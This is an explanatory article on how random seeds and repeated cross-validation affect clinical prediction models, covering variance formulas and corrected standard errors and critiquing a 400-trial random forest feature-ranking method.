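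Regression models make this especially clear. A LASSO regression with a fixed penalty normally has a single best solution, so a standard solver would give the patient in the last row of the table the same 20% risk every time. A researcher who changed only the training seed would see no variation at all, even though other samples could have given that patient a risk anywhere from about 0 to 80%. (If cross-validation chooses the penalty, the seed that divides the patients can also affect the result, but that is split noise.)

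Riley and colleagues warn that bootstrap samples drawn from a small or unrepresentative dataset may underestimate the true instability, since they can't include kinds of patients the researchers never recruited. The multiverse would also be larger if it included other reasonable methods, such as a random forest instead of a regression.

### A case where seeds hardly mattered

*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no effect of the seed on AUC. The researchers converted five existing models for predicting death within a year of a heart transplant into 20 nomograms, which are charts that give points for each of a patient's measurements and convert the total into a risk. They used 32,543 patients for training and 9,255 later patients for validation, and repeated the conversion with three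 seeds.

No nomogram's AUC changed by more than 0.003. The confidence intervals, which reflect the limited number of validation patients, were about 0.040 wide. A range of 0.003 among three results suggests a standard deviation of about 0.0018, compared with about 0.010 from the choice of patients. Adding that much seed noise would widen the intervals by only about 1.5%, so running hundreds of seeds would have made the AUC only slightly more precise.

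This test of seed variance was limited because Pigot and colleagues did not change the five original models or the values they had filled in for missing data. The seed affected only the later steps: a randomised solver, the starting weights of some small neural networks, and the search for their settings. Some other results were less stable than AUC. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly, changed by up to 0.12, and one type of nomogram kept between 19 and 26 terms.

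They also did not report how much individual patients' predicted risks changed between seeds, so the study doesn't conflict with Miller and Blume's, where accuracy was very stable even though a patient's predicted risk changed by several percentage points.

### When seeds matter

Whether seeds have any effect depends first on how an algorithm fits its model. A logistic regression has one best solution, but stochastic gradient descent stops somewhere near it, at a point that depends on the seed. This is probably why more data did not help in Miller and Blume's simulation, where the width from seeds was 8.3 points with 500 patients and 10.5 with 5,000. A neural network has many solutions that fit about equally well, so the seed can also determine which one it reaches. This can happen even when the network has no more adjustable numbers than there are patients, as the one-layer network shows.

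Flexibility and seed variance are separate, however. The polynomial regression had no seed variance, but with 500 redrawn patients its predictions varied more than the one-layer network's. So a model that gives identical results for every seed can still be one of the least reliable for an individual patient.

The 400-trial method of Vos and colleagues retrains random forests, which Miller and Blume did not test. For a forest whose predicted risk is the share of trees that vote for the disease, the seed variance follows from the number of trees. Once the training data are fixed, each tree is an independent random draw. If a share $v$ of all possible trees would vote for the disease, the predicted risk from $T$ trees has a standard deviation of

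$$\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{T}}.$$

For a patient with $v = 0.45$, the central 95% of predictions spans about 8.7 percentage points with 500 trees and 2.8 with 5,000. Averaging the predictions of ten separately seeded forests of 500 trees narrows this range as much as growing one forest of 5,000. Neither changes $v$, which depends on the patients in the training data.

Sample size affects variation from the choice of training patients more than variation from seeds. When Miller and Blume increased the training group from 500 to 5,000, the range of the two-layer network's predictions narrowed by about a third with new seeds and by more than two-thirds with new training patients. Seeds therefore cause a larger share of the remaining variation in large datasets, although each patient's predicted risk is more stable overall. The choice of training patients is usually a bigger problem than the seed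 in the small datasets where researchers most often worry about seeds.

Whether a change in predicted risk also changes the treatment decision depends on how far the risk is from the treatment threshold. For simulated patients with a true risk between 20% and 30%, retraining the two-layer network with new seeds gave a width of 9.9 points but a flip rate of only 0.004, because nearly all the predictions stayed below 53%. Riley and colleagues give a similar example of a patient whose predicted risk could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. If doctors treat everyone above 5% or 10%, that uncertainty may not matter.

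It is less clear how much harm the remaining flips do. If the threshold correctly balances the benefits and harms of treatment, patients whose true risk is close to it have little to gain or lose either way. Riley and colleagues accept that an unstable model can still improve a population's health, for example by directing statins to people whose predicted risk of heart disease is above 10%. But they argue that most consultations aim to help one person, so researchers should still try to make individual predictions stable. Miller and Blume object to the arbitrariness itself, since a random starting point may determine a patient's treatment as much as the patient's medical data do. Both groups recommend the more stable model when two perform about equally well, which in Miller and Blume's experiments meant logistic regression.

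### Where the twofold claim comes from

Vos and colleagues motivate their method partly with the claim that changing the random seed can inflate a model's estimated performance by as much as twofold. They cite a 2022 workshop paper by Ahmed and Lofstead for this claim in one place, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017, presented at a conference in 2018) in another. Their wording closely follows a short JAMA article by Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020), *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*. Beam and colleagues also cite Henderson and colleagues for the figure, but don't mention that the experiment was not medical.

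Henderson and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They trained a program ten times to control a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, using identical settings but different random seeds. They then divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves were far apart, and the difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.0016$).

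The experiment shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often it does. If researchers randomly divide ten runs of the same program into two groups, a valid test should find a significant difference only about one time in 20.

Seed effects are also likely to be larger in reinforcement learning than in clinical prediction. In reinforcement learning, the program's actions determine what it experiences next, so a small random difference early in training can lead to very different training data, whereas a clinical model trains on the same patient records whatever the seed. The scoring scales also differ. Rewards in HalfCheetah can reach several thousand, and for one algorithm, the 95% confidence interval for the average reward over five seeds ran from 2,288 to 5,131. AUC cannot exceed 1, so a model that already performs better than chance cannot double its AUC.

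## What an average over repeated splits estimates

Suppose researchers run five-fold cross-validation on the 48 people in the Alzheimer's dataset, then repeat it with new random divisions and average the scores. With more repeats, the average approaches the mean score over every possible division of those 48 people into five parts. Another 48 people from the same population would have a different mean. Extra repeats therefore estimate the mean for this dataset more precisely, but they add no information about anyone outside it.

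### Sampling variance plus split noise

In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, Nathaniel O'Connell and Jaime Speiser express this as an exact formula. The score from one run on a dataset $D$ is $\mu(D) + e$, where $\mu(D)$ is the mean over all possible divisions of that dataset and $e$ is the deviation caused by the division the researchers happened to use. Averaging $R$ independent runs leaves $\mu(D)$ unchanged and divides the variance of $e$ by $R$, so

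$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average of } R \text{ runs}) = V_{\text{sampling}} + \frac{V_{\text{split}}}{R}.$$

Here $V_{\text{sampling}}$ is the variance of $\mu(D)$ across datasets, and $V_{\text{split}}$ is the split noise of a single run. The formula holds for any sample size, as long as the patients are independent draws from one population.

For example, suppose a score would have a standard deviation of 0.040 from sampling variance alone and 0.020 from split noise alone. The standard deviation of a single run is then $\sqrt{0.040^2 + 0.020^2} \approx 0.045$. Averaging ten repeats lowers it to 0.0405 and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.04005, but no number of repeats can bring it below 0.040.

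The variance in this formula leaves out training seeds because O'Connell and Speiser assume that any randomness in training is either fixed or already averaged out. But the same reasoning applies to seeds. If every run uses a new split and a new training seed, $e$ includes noise from both, and averaging divides the variance from each by $R$.

### Why random splits need more models

Every patient affects a cross-validated score in two ways, by being tested and by helping to train the models that predict other patients. Let $v_i$ be patient $i$'s share of all the test predictions and $w_i$ the same patient's share of all the training. For a given set of splits, and for scores that average over patients, O'Connell and Speiser show that the variance is

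$$\sigma_V^2 \sum_i v_i^2 + \sigma_T^2 \sum_i w_i^2 + 2\gamma \sum_i v_i w_i + \text{joint effects}.$$

The constant $\sigma_V^2$ measures how much patients differ in how easy they are to predict, and $\sigma_T^2$ measures how much they differ in their effect on a model they help train. The covariance between ease of prediction and effect on the model is $\gamma$. The joint effects come from combinations of two or more patients, and for most stable models they matter less as the dataset grows.

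The shares add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when every patient has the same share, $1/n$. K-fold cross-validation always gives patients equal shares, because each repeat tests every patient once and trains on every patient $k-1$ times. O'Connell and Speiser call such a design balanced.

Monte Carlo cross-validation is not balanced. Five random splits of the 48 people, each testing ten, miss some people entirely and test about 13 at least twice. The score gives extra weight to the people who happen to come up often. For $S$ random splits that test a fraction $q$ of the patients and train on a fraction $p$, the testing term is on average

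$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{p}{qS}\right).$$

For 80/20 splits the bracket is $1 + 4/S$. A single split multiplies the testing term by five because it tests only a fifth of the patients. Five random splits raise the term by 80% compared with one run of five-fold cross-validation, although both train five models on 80% of the data. Twenty splits raise it by 20%, and a hundred by 4%. Both methods reach the same sampling variance after enough repetition, but random splits need many more models.

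K-fold cross-validation still has some split noise, because the split determines which people are tested together and whose data are used to train each model. AUC adds more noise when researchers calculate it separately in each fold and average the results. With 14 patients and 34 controls, five-fold cross-validation then compares only about 96 of the 476 possible patient-control pairs, and each new split compares a different set. Pooling all the predictions would use every pair, but it would also compare predictions from different models, which the AUC version of the formula does not cover.

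### How much split noise there is to remove

O'Connell and Speiser checked their formula on simulated data. They drew 100,000 datasets of each size from a known population with two measurements per person, and predicted outcomes with a smoother, a model that averages the outcomes of similar people. To measure split noise separately, they divided each of 6,000 datasets 30 times. The measured variances were 0.99 to 1.06 times the predicted values, and the measured split noise was 0.90 to 1.05 times its predicted value.

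The table shows what their AUC measurements imply with 250 people per dataset. The last column is the standard deviation that would remain after unlimited repetition.

| Design | SD of AUC | Share of variance from split noise | SD without split noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.0293 | 11% | 0.0277 |
| Fivefold | 0.0278 | 4% | 0.0273 |
| Tenfold | 0.0279 | 5% | 0.0272 |
| Ten random 50/50 splits | 0.0291 | 10% | 0.0276 |
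| Ten random 90/10 splits | 0.0387 | 51% | 0.0272 |

The average over ten random 90/10 splits had 1.9 times the variance of the average from one tenfold cross-validation run, which also trains ten models. Averaging over many more random splits would remove about half of that variance. Repeating the tenfold run, even without limit, would lower its standard deviation by less than 3%. Increasing the dataset from 250 to 1,000 people halved the tenfold run's standard deviation to 0.0134.

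These simulations included more people than many clinical datasets do, and their model changes smoothly with its training data. Split noise matters more for models that can change abruptly. In a further check, O'Connell and Speiser used 25 observations and a model that copies the outcome of the most similar training case. Their results imply that split noise made up about 14% of the variance of one fivefold run, so unlimited repetition would lower the standard deviation by about 7%. Random forests with deep trees may fall between these two models, since each tree bases its prediction on a few similar patients but the forest averages many trees.

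Leave-one-out cross-validation has no split noise. Its training groups overlap almost completely, but this does not raise the main terms of the variance formula, because it does not change any patient's share of the training. The formula therefore does not support the claim, often made by researchers, that the overlap makes the variance high. In the simulations with 250 people, the variance of the mean squared error fell from 0.0243 for twofold cross-validation to 0.0214 for fivefold, 0.0211 for tenfold and 0.0210 for leave-one-out. O'Connell and Speiser expect this order for most models, though exceptions are mathematically possible.

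### Three quantities a score might estimate

Repeated cross-validation converges on the mean performance over all splits of the dataset in hand. A hospital that plans to use a model wants a different quantity, that model's performance on future patients. A researcher choosing between algorithms may care more about a third quantity, the average performance of all the models an algorithm would produce from other samples of the same size.

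That mean is still a useful estimate of how well models perform when trained on the slightly smaller groups that cross-validation uses, such as 80% of the patients in five-fold cross-validation. It is right on average across many datasets, but sampling variance can make it too high or too low for a single dataset. It usually slightly underestimates the performance of a final model trained on all the patients, because that model learns from more data.

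Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, showed that the score is closer to an estimate of average performance than of the final model's performance, even though that model was trained on the same patients. They proved this for ordinary least-squares regression in which the random variation in the outcome follows a bell curve of constant width. Here, once the patients' measurements are fixed, the fitted model's coefficients are statistically independent of its residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted outcomes. The model's true error depends on the coefficients, whereas the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals.

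Suppose two hospitals have patients with identical measurements but different chance variation in their outcomes. Each hospital fits a regression, and one model is better by luck, but the cross-validation scores can't show which. Either hospital could judge its own model by the other's score and, on average, estimate the model's error no less accurately. Repeating the splits doesn't change this, because every repeat uses the same residuals.

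The separation is less complete for other models. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found that the score correlated weakly and positively with the fitted model's true error, and was only slightly closer to the average error than to that model's error. For example, with 100 people and 20 variables, intervals designed to miss 10% of the time missed the fitted model's error in 14% of simulations and the average error in 12%. The two errors become almost equal as the number of people grows and the number of variables stays fixed, so the distinction eventually stops mattering, but a dataset with 48 people and 23 variables is far from that point.

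### An interval that shrinks without new patients

Confusing these quantities does the most harm when researchers calculate a confidence interval from repeated runs. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, tested such intervals on nine public datasets of 3,196 to 48,842 cases, each large enough to stand in for a whole population. They drew 200 cases from each dataset, trained a decision tree and a naive Bayes model on them, and used the remaining cases to find each model's true accuracy. They then calculated 95% intervals from one, ten and thirty runs of tenfold cross-validation, and repeated the procedure with samples of 1,000.

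The table shows how many of the 18 intervals contained the true accuracy and the average distance between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Correct intervals, 200 cases | Correct intervals, 1,000 cases | Average error, 200 cases | Average error, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenfold run | 14 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Ten repeats | 5 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
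| Thirty repeats | 2 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

For a decision tree that predicts income from census records (the "adult" dataset), more repeats narrowed the interval until it excluded the true accuracy of 76.1%. One run gave a wide interval of 65.8–78.2%, which contained the true value. Ten repeats gave 69.9–73.8% and thirty gave 71.0–73.3%, while the estimate stayed at about 72%. The widths match a formula that treats every prediction as a new independent case, so thirty repeats on 200 cases count as 6,000 cases.

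Vanwinckelen and Blockeel conclude that repeated cross-validation is not useful for estimating how well a model will perform in practice. Their results are strong evidence against the intervals but weaker evidence against repetition, which did not harm the estimates. Ten repeats reduced the average error from 3.6 points to 2.9, although about 40% of that gain came from a single decision tree. Intervals with the width from one run, centred on the average of ten or thirty repeats, would have been correct in 15 of 18 cases.

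Repeating the split also helped much less than having more data. Thirty repeats reduced the average error by 0.7 points, while a sample five times as large reduced it by 2.3. The study appears to have drawn only one sample of each size from each dataset, so the exact counts could easily have been different, but the intervals' failure is too large to be due to chance.

The same mistake appears in clinical research. For the logistic regression on 681 heart patients, Singh and colleagues reported a 95% interval for AUC of 0.769–0.835 from the tenfold run with the highest score, and 0.787–0.808 for the highest score with ten repeats. The width fell from 0.066 to 0.021, a factor of 3.1, which is close to the square root of ten, even though the number of patients had not changed. The researchers had pooled the predictions from all ten repeats before calculating the interval, so the formula counted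 each patient ten times.

Their bootstrap intervals were narrower still. Each of the 500 bootstrap samples left out about 37% of the patients for testing, so each patient contributed about 184 predictions. Dividing 0.066 by $\sqrt{184}$ gives 0.005, the width of the reported interval for logistic regression. For naive Bayes, the highest bootstrap AUC was 0.766, but its reported interval, 0.748–0.753, did not contain that estimate. This was possible because Singh and colleagues averaged the AUC over the bootstrap samples but calculated the interval from the combined list.

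The study's results also show that using ten repeats instead of one should have narrowed the interval by about 2%, not 68%. The AUCs from 100 single tenfold runs covered a range of 0.019, which for 100 draws from a bell curve corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0038. With ten repeats the range was 0.006, corresponding to a standard deviation of 0.0012. This matches the drop by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ that the variance formula predicts for split noise. The interval from one run implies a standard error of about 0.017 from the choice of patients. With split noise included, the standard error is 0.0172 for one run and 0.0168 for ten repeats.

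### What repetition is good for

Repetition makes a result easier to reproduce, even if it hardly improves the score as an estimate for new patients. Two analysts who each ran tenfold cross-validation once on Singh's data could report AUCs of 0.783 and 0.802 for the same logistic regression. With ten repeats each, their AUCs would differ by at most 0.006 across the seeds that Singh and colleagues tried. A researcher would then gain little by trying several seeds and reporting the best score.

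Repetition also makes comparisons between models more stable. With single tenfold runs, the AUC ranges for logistic regression and the random forest overlapped, so two teams using different seeds could disagree about which model was better. With ten repeats, the forest's AUC was equal or higher whichever seeds the teams used. Researchers can remove some of this noise without repetition by testing both models on the same splits, as Singh and colleagues did.

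Comparing two models is often easier than measuring how good either one is, a point Bates and colleagues take from earlier work. Both models are tested on the same easy and difficult patients, so part of the sampling variance cancels out when their scores are compared, though some remains. Agreement between seeds shows that the forest does better on these 681 patients, but logistic regression could do better on a new sample of 681.

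These benefits address part of Vanwinckelen and Blockeel's objection. Repeating cross-validation is a reasonable way to keep a result from depending on an arbitrary seed, but the resulting stability does not measure how well the model will do elsewhere.

### Correcting the standard error for random splits

Researchers who use Monte Carlo cross-validation often report a standard error, calculated as the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of splits. It measures uncertainty about the mean score over all possible splits of one dataset. It approaches zero as the number of splits increases because it leaves out the variance from sampling a different dataset.

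Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores from $S$ random splits, the corrected variance of their average is

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{S} + \frac{\text{test size}}{\text{training size}}\right).$$

The second term comes from the overlap between splits. Two random test groups that each contain 20% of the patients share a fifth of their members on average, so Nadeau and Bengio assume that the groups' scores have a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.2. If a single score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $S$ scores has variance $\sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/S\right)$. The spread between splits of one dataset doesn't include the variation that the scores share, so $s^2$ estimates only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Replacing $\sigma^2$ with $s^2/(1-\rho)$ gives $s^2\left(1/S + \rho/(1-\rho)\right)$. With $\rho = 0.2$, the second term is $0.2/0.8$,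 the ratio of test size to training size.

For 100 splits at 80/20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the uncorrected standard error is $0.05/\sqrt{100} = 0.005$. The corrected standard error is $0.05\sqrt{0.01 + 0.25}$, or about 0.025. If the average AUC is 0.80, the correction widens the 95% interval from 0.79–0.81 to 0.75–0.85. The table shows how the two standard errors change as the number of splits increases.

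| Random 80/20 splits | Uncorrected standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

When An and colleagues split the meningioma scans 1,000 times, the average AUC on the harder task was 0.799, with a standard deviation of 0.045 between splits. The uncorrected formula gives a standard error of 0.0014 and an interval of 0.796–0.802. The correction for 70/30 splits raises the standard error to 0.029 and widens the interval to 0.74–0.86. The Hanley–McNeil approximation for AUC gives a similar standard error, about 0.030, if all 258 patients serve as test patients.

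The assumption about the correlation is sometimes wrong because it allows for shared test patients but not for all the effects of retraining on overlapping groups. O'Connell and Speiser show that in large samples the correction is accurate when a model is scored on the same quantity that its training minimises, such as log-loss for logistic regression. For other scores, including AUC, the corrected standard error can be too large or too small. With the constants from their simulation, the corrected standard error for many 80/20 splits would be about 4% too large for AUC and about 31% too small for the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes. The correction is still much more accurate than a formula that lets the standard error fall to zero.

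### Why k-fold has no simple standard error

K-fold cross-validation tests each patient once, so it is tempting to treat the $n$ errors as independent and divide their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. The errors are correlated, however, because the models share training patients and because each patient helps train the models that predict others. Following a 2004 analysis by Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet, Bates and colleagues write the variance of the score as

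$$\frac{a_1 + (m-1)\,a_2 + (n-m)\,a_3}{n},$$

where $m = n/k$ is the number of patients in each part, $a_1$ is the variance of one patient's error, $a_2$ is the covariance between two patients in the same part, and $a_3$ is the covariance between two patients in different parts. The usual standard error sets $a_2$ and $a_3$ to zero. Even very weak correlations matter, because there are so many pairs. With 50 patients, a correlation of only 0.01 between every two errors raises the variance by 49%.

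Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can estimate this variance from one run of k-fold cross-validation and be right on average for every possible population. If the dataset happens to contain several misleading patients who make all the models worse, the errors tend to rise together, which looks the same within that run as a harder prediction problem. Repeating the run doesn't reveal the difference, because every repeat includes the same patients. The proof doesn't rule out methods that make further assumptions, accept some bias or train additional models.

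*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) adds an assumption of stability, which roughly means that replacing one training patient barely changes the model's errors on other patients. Bayle and colleagues prove that an interval from a single $k$-fold run then becomes accurate as the dataset grows. The interval is for the average error of the $k$ models trained in that run, which is not one of the three quantities above. Bates and colleagues point out that stability may fail when a dataset is small or has many variables.

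If researchers instead want the average performance over other samples, such an interval can be too narrow because it omits variation from retraining. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, the missing terms made up 45% of the main part of the variance for the Brier score, so the standard error would be about 26% too small. For AUC, the missing terms were slightly negative overall, so the standard error would be about 3% too large. The DeLong formula that Singh and colleagues used also treats the fitted models as fixed, so even their interval from a single tenfold run is approximate.

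### Intervals that account for retraining

The usual interval can be too narrow when data have few people and many variables. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 people with 1,000 variables, only four of which affected the outcome, and fitted a penalised logistic regression. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

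Their solution measures the error of cross-validation directly. They set aside one part of the data and run cross-validation on the rest to get a predicted error. They then train a model on all of the rest and test it on the part set aside to get an observed error. The squared difference between the two reflects both the inaccuracy of cross-validation and the noise of testing on a small group. They estimate that noise from the test patients and subtract it. They average the results over every part and many random divisions, adjust for sample size, and take the square root to get a standard error.

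Bates and colleagues call this nested cross-validation. Researchers also use that name for a scheme that tunes a model, but here the inner loop estimates how wrong a cross-validation score tends to be. Repeating the procedure over 200 random divisions makes the estimate of uncertainty more stable, but it doesn't shrink the interval toward zero.

They tested the method on two large public datasets by fitting models to small samples and using the remaining cases to find each model's true error. One dataset is used to predict crime rates in US communities, and the other to distinguish corn from oats in radar and optical measurements of farmland. The table shows how often intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time actually missed it.

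| Dataset | Sample | Usual cross-validation interval | Nested interval | One 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 50 | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Crime | 100 | 17% | 9% | 25% |
| Crops | 50 | 14% | 8% | 35% |
| Crops | 100 | 12% | 9% | 19% |

The nested intervals were much closer to the target but had to be wider. For the smaller crime samples, they were 2.8 times as wide as the usual intervals and still missed too often. The single split did worst because its interval came from only 10 or 20 test cases and described the final model, which was trained on more data than the model that was tested.

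Another approach (Cai et al., 2025) applies the bootstrap to the whole cross-validation procedure. It draws new samples from the original patients, runs cross-validation on each one, and statistically removes the noise from splitting to estimate sampling variance. According to O'Connell and Speiser, this includes the main effects of retraining and targets average performance over other samples, but needs thousands of model fits to give a precise answer.

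Nested cross-validation also takes a lot of computation. It fits about 1,000 times as many models as one run of ordinary cross-validation, or roughly 10,000 when the data are split into ten parts. That is still fewer than the 19,200 forests the 400-trial method can require for 48 people. Nested cross-validation took about ten seconds on a personal computer for the simulated dataset of 90 people.

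## The repeated random trials method, step by step

The 400-trial method of Vos and colleagues changes only the training seed between trials, so it can reduce seed variance but not sampling variance. It produces an accuracy score, but its main purpose is to rank features for each person and for the whole group.

### The algorithm

The published version has six steps:

1. Number the people from 1 to $n$, and leave out person $i$.
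2. For trial $t$, set the seed to $i + t$.
3. Train a random forest on everyone except person $i$, using stratification.
4. Predict person $i$'s outcome. If the prediction is right, record the forest's most important features. If it is wrong, record nothing.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 400 trials, then combine the recorded features into a ranking for person $i$.
6. Once every person has a ranking, combine these in the same way into a ranking for the group.

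In the Alzheimer's dataset of 48 people, the forests for person 1 use seeds 2 to 401. If 390 of them classify her correctly, her ranking comes only from those 390.

In step 5, Vos and colleagues group the recorded "feature importance sets" and look for the sets that occur most often, but they don't specify whether to count whole sets or single features. The two methods can select different features. Suppose that 160 forests rank features A and B highest, 120 rank A and C highest, and 120 rank C and D highest. Counting whole sets selects A and B. Counting single features gives 280 for A, 240 for C, 160 for B and 120 for D, which selects A and C. With 23 features there are 33,649 possible sets of five, so the most common set could occur in only a small share of the trials.

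Vos and colleagues described the same procedure in less detail in their December 2024 preprint. They wrote that the seed came from the person's index and the trial number, without mentioning the sum, and called the combining step "voting" instead of "aggregation", the term in the published version. They also listed SHAP and LIME as importance measures alongside the forest's built-in one. In the published version, they explain that they used only the built-in measure because SHAP and LIME were sensitive to the seed and slow to compute. They also added accuracy scores for a diabetes dataset and a defence of how the method chooses seeds.

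### The authors' case for the method

In personalised medicine, a general model finds patterns across a population but may miss differences between patients due to genes, environment or lifestyle. A separate model for each patient could capture these differences, but it would need more data on that patient and regular updating, which Vos and colleagues consider impractical for many clinical trials. Their method is meant to give explanations for both the group and the individual from one general model.

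They also argue that doctors and regulators need consistent explanations. If a forest selects one set of biomarkers with seed 42 and another with seed 43, a doctor has little reason to trust either. Reporting the features that recur across 400 seeds would remove that arbitrariness. In the preprint, they suggest that hospitals could then choose tests by cost, risk and invasiveness, and collect only the markers that matter for a given patient.

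The idea of averaging over seeds came partly from Henderson and colleagues, who recommended comparing algorithms over multiple trials with different seeds. Vos and colleagues describe the Henderson paper as a study of random forests in medicine, but it is about reinforcement learning. Vos and colleagues acknowledge that an important feature may not cause the disease, that the method does not correct bias or confounding, and that it takes longer than tenfold cross-validation.

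They are right that a ranking that depends on an arbitrary seed is a poor basis for choosing biomarkers, and retraining with many seeds is a direct way to measure that dependence. Whether this procedure works as intended depends on the tests they ran and on some details of its design.

### Nine datasets, one of them doubtful

After rerunning a published analysis of schizophrenia trials with new seeds, Vos and colleagues tested their method on eight public datasets. Going by their descriptions, four are medical: breast cancer (683 people), diabetes (351), glaucoma (196) and Alzheimer's disease (48). The other four cover colleges, cars, glass samples and diamonds, and have between 32 and 5,000 records each. The researchers compared their method with an 80/20 split, tenfold cross-validation, leave-one-subject-out validation and leave-one-out cross-validation, running these standard schemes with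 seeds 42 and 43.

The article shows feature rankings for only three of the eight: breast cancer, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease. For the rest, Vos and colleagues report similar observations and refer readers to their public code.

The diabetes dataset probably contains radar measurements rather than diabetes records. Vos and colleagues cite a 1988 study of diabetes among Pima women in Arizona, whose data usually appear as 768 records with eight measurements each. But their table lists 351 records and 35 features, three of them categorical, which matches a well-known radar dataset. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, that dataset contains 351 radar returns from Goose Bay in Labrador, each with 34 measurements of signals aimed at free electrons in the upper atmosphere. Returns are labelled "good" if they show some structure there and "bad" if they pass straight through. R Documentation's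 *Ionosphere* describes two of the measurements as nominal, so including the label gives 35 features, three of them categorical.

| | "Diabetes" in Vos and colleagues | Radar data | Cited diabetes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 351 | 351 | 768 |
| Columns, including the outcome | 35 | 35 | 9 |
| Categorical columns | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The accuracy scores also suggest that Vos and colleagues used a different dataset from the diabetes data they cite. Models usually classify 75–80% of the people in the diabetes data correctly, while Vos and colleagues report scores between 91 and 97%. The R package mlbench contains both datasets, so it would be easy to load the wrong one.

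A mix-up would affect the medical claims, because only two of the three published sets of rankings would come from patients, and the "subject" whose personal ranking appears in the article would be a radar return. It would not affect the findings about seeds, since a random forest works the same way on radar signals as on blood tests.

### Four records and an effect size of two

Vos and colleagues' strongest evidence that the seed affects accuracy comes from this dataset. They report accuracy, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (sensitivity). Together, these determine the number of errors, and all four results are consistent with a test group of 70 records, 27 of them positive.

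| Validation | Seed | Correct, out of 70 | Accuracy | False positives | Missed positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 split | 42 | 64 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| 80/20 split | 43 | 68 | 97.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Tenfold | 42 | 64 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Tenfold | 43 | 65 | 92.9% | 3 | 2 |

Vos and colleagues call these results significantly different, but they differ by four records with the 80/20 split and one with tenfold cross-validation. If four records changed and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change the same way one time in eight. If the seed also changed the split, which is unclear from the article, random variation between splits could explain the difference, because 93% accuracy on a test group of 70 has a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

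Tenfold cross-validation on 351 records should test all 351, yet the scores in the tenfold rows are consistent with a test set of 70. The researchers may have used cross-validation within the training group and then scored the model on the same held-out fifth as before. If so, the table compares two ways of training a model and contains no cross-validated scores.

To show that the seed effect is large, Vos and colleagues report Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results. They give 1.99 for the 80/20 split and 2.00 for tenfold cross-validation. But each seed has only one accuracy score, so there is no spread within a seed to divide by. A likely explanation is that they used the standard deviation of the two scores themselves. For any two different numbers $a$ and $b$, that standard deviation is $|a-b|/2$, and so

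$$d = \frac{|a-b|}{|a-b|/2} = 2.$$

The result is always 2, whether the scores differ by 50 percentage points or by 0.1. This would explain why the two validation schemes have almost the same effect size, although one gap (5.7 points) is four times as large as the other (1.4 points). An effect size calculated this way contains no information about how much accuracy varies between seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy over 400 seeds would measure that variation, but Vos and colleagues do not report it, although they could have calculated it from the method's own trials.

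Accuracy and rankings also changed independently of each other. With the 80/20 split, the two seeds gave the same feature ranking, even though accuracy differed by four records. With tenfold cross-validation, the rankings differed considerably, but accuracy differed by only one record. A stable accuracy score therefore does not guarantee a stable ranking, which supports Vos and colleagues' decision to study rankings directly.

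### When the rankings settled

On the breast cancer data, cell size was the most important feature with the 80/20 split for both seeds, but the features ranked second to fifth changed with the seed. With tenfold or leave-one-subject-out validation, the top feature was the number of bare nuclei (cell nuclei without surrounding cytoplasm). Vos and colleagues then applied their own method and found that the group ranking settled within 256 trials, while on the supposed diabetes data it took 400. They tried between 50 and 1,000 trials and set the maximum at 400 because the rankings no longer varied after that.

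The share of trials in which a feature reaches the top five gets closer to its long-run value as trials accumulate, even on a dataset in which no feature is related to the disease. If a feature reaches the top five in 60% of all possible forests, its observed share after $T$ trials has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / T}$, which is 6.9 percentage points after 50 trials, 3.1 after 256 and 2.4 after 400. Growing one much larger forest would have nearly the same effect as averaging many forests. The R packages for random forests typically grow only 500 trees by default, according to *Optimising random forest for prediction based decision-making processes*.

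The number of trials needed depends on how close the features' long-run shares are. After 400 trials, a feature with a long-run share of 60% will almost always rank above one with 40%, but it could easily rank below one with 58%. Vos and colleagues do not define when they consider a ranking stable, so 256 and 400 may not apply to other datasets, or to a stricter definition on the same data.

They also do not report the most direct test, which is to run the whole method twice with different seeds and compare the two rankings. The seeds follow from a formula, so rerunning the unchanged code on the same computer should produce the same ranking. One way to get different seeds is to add 10,000 to each. Without such a comparison, there is no measure of how much the method reduces the variation between rankings, although Vos and colleagues describe the reduction as significant.

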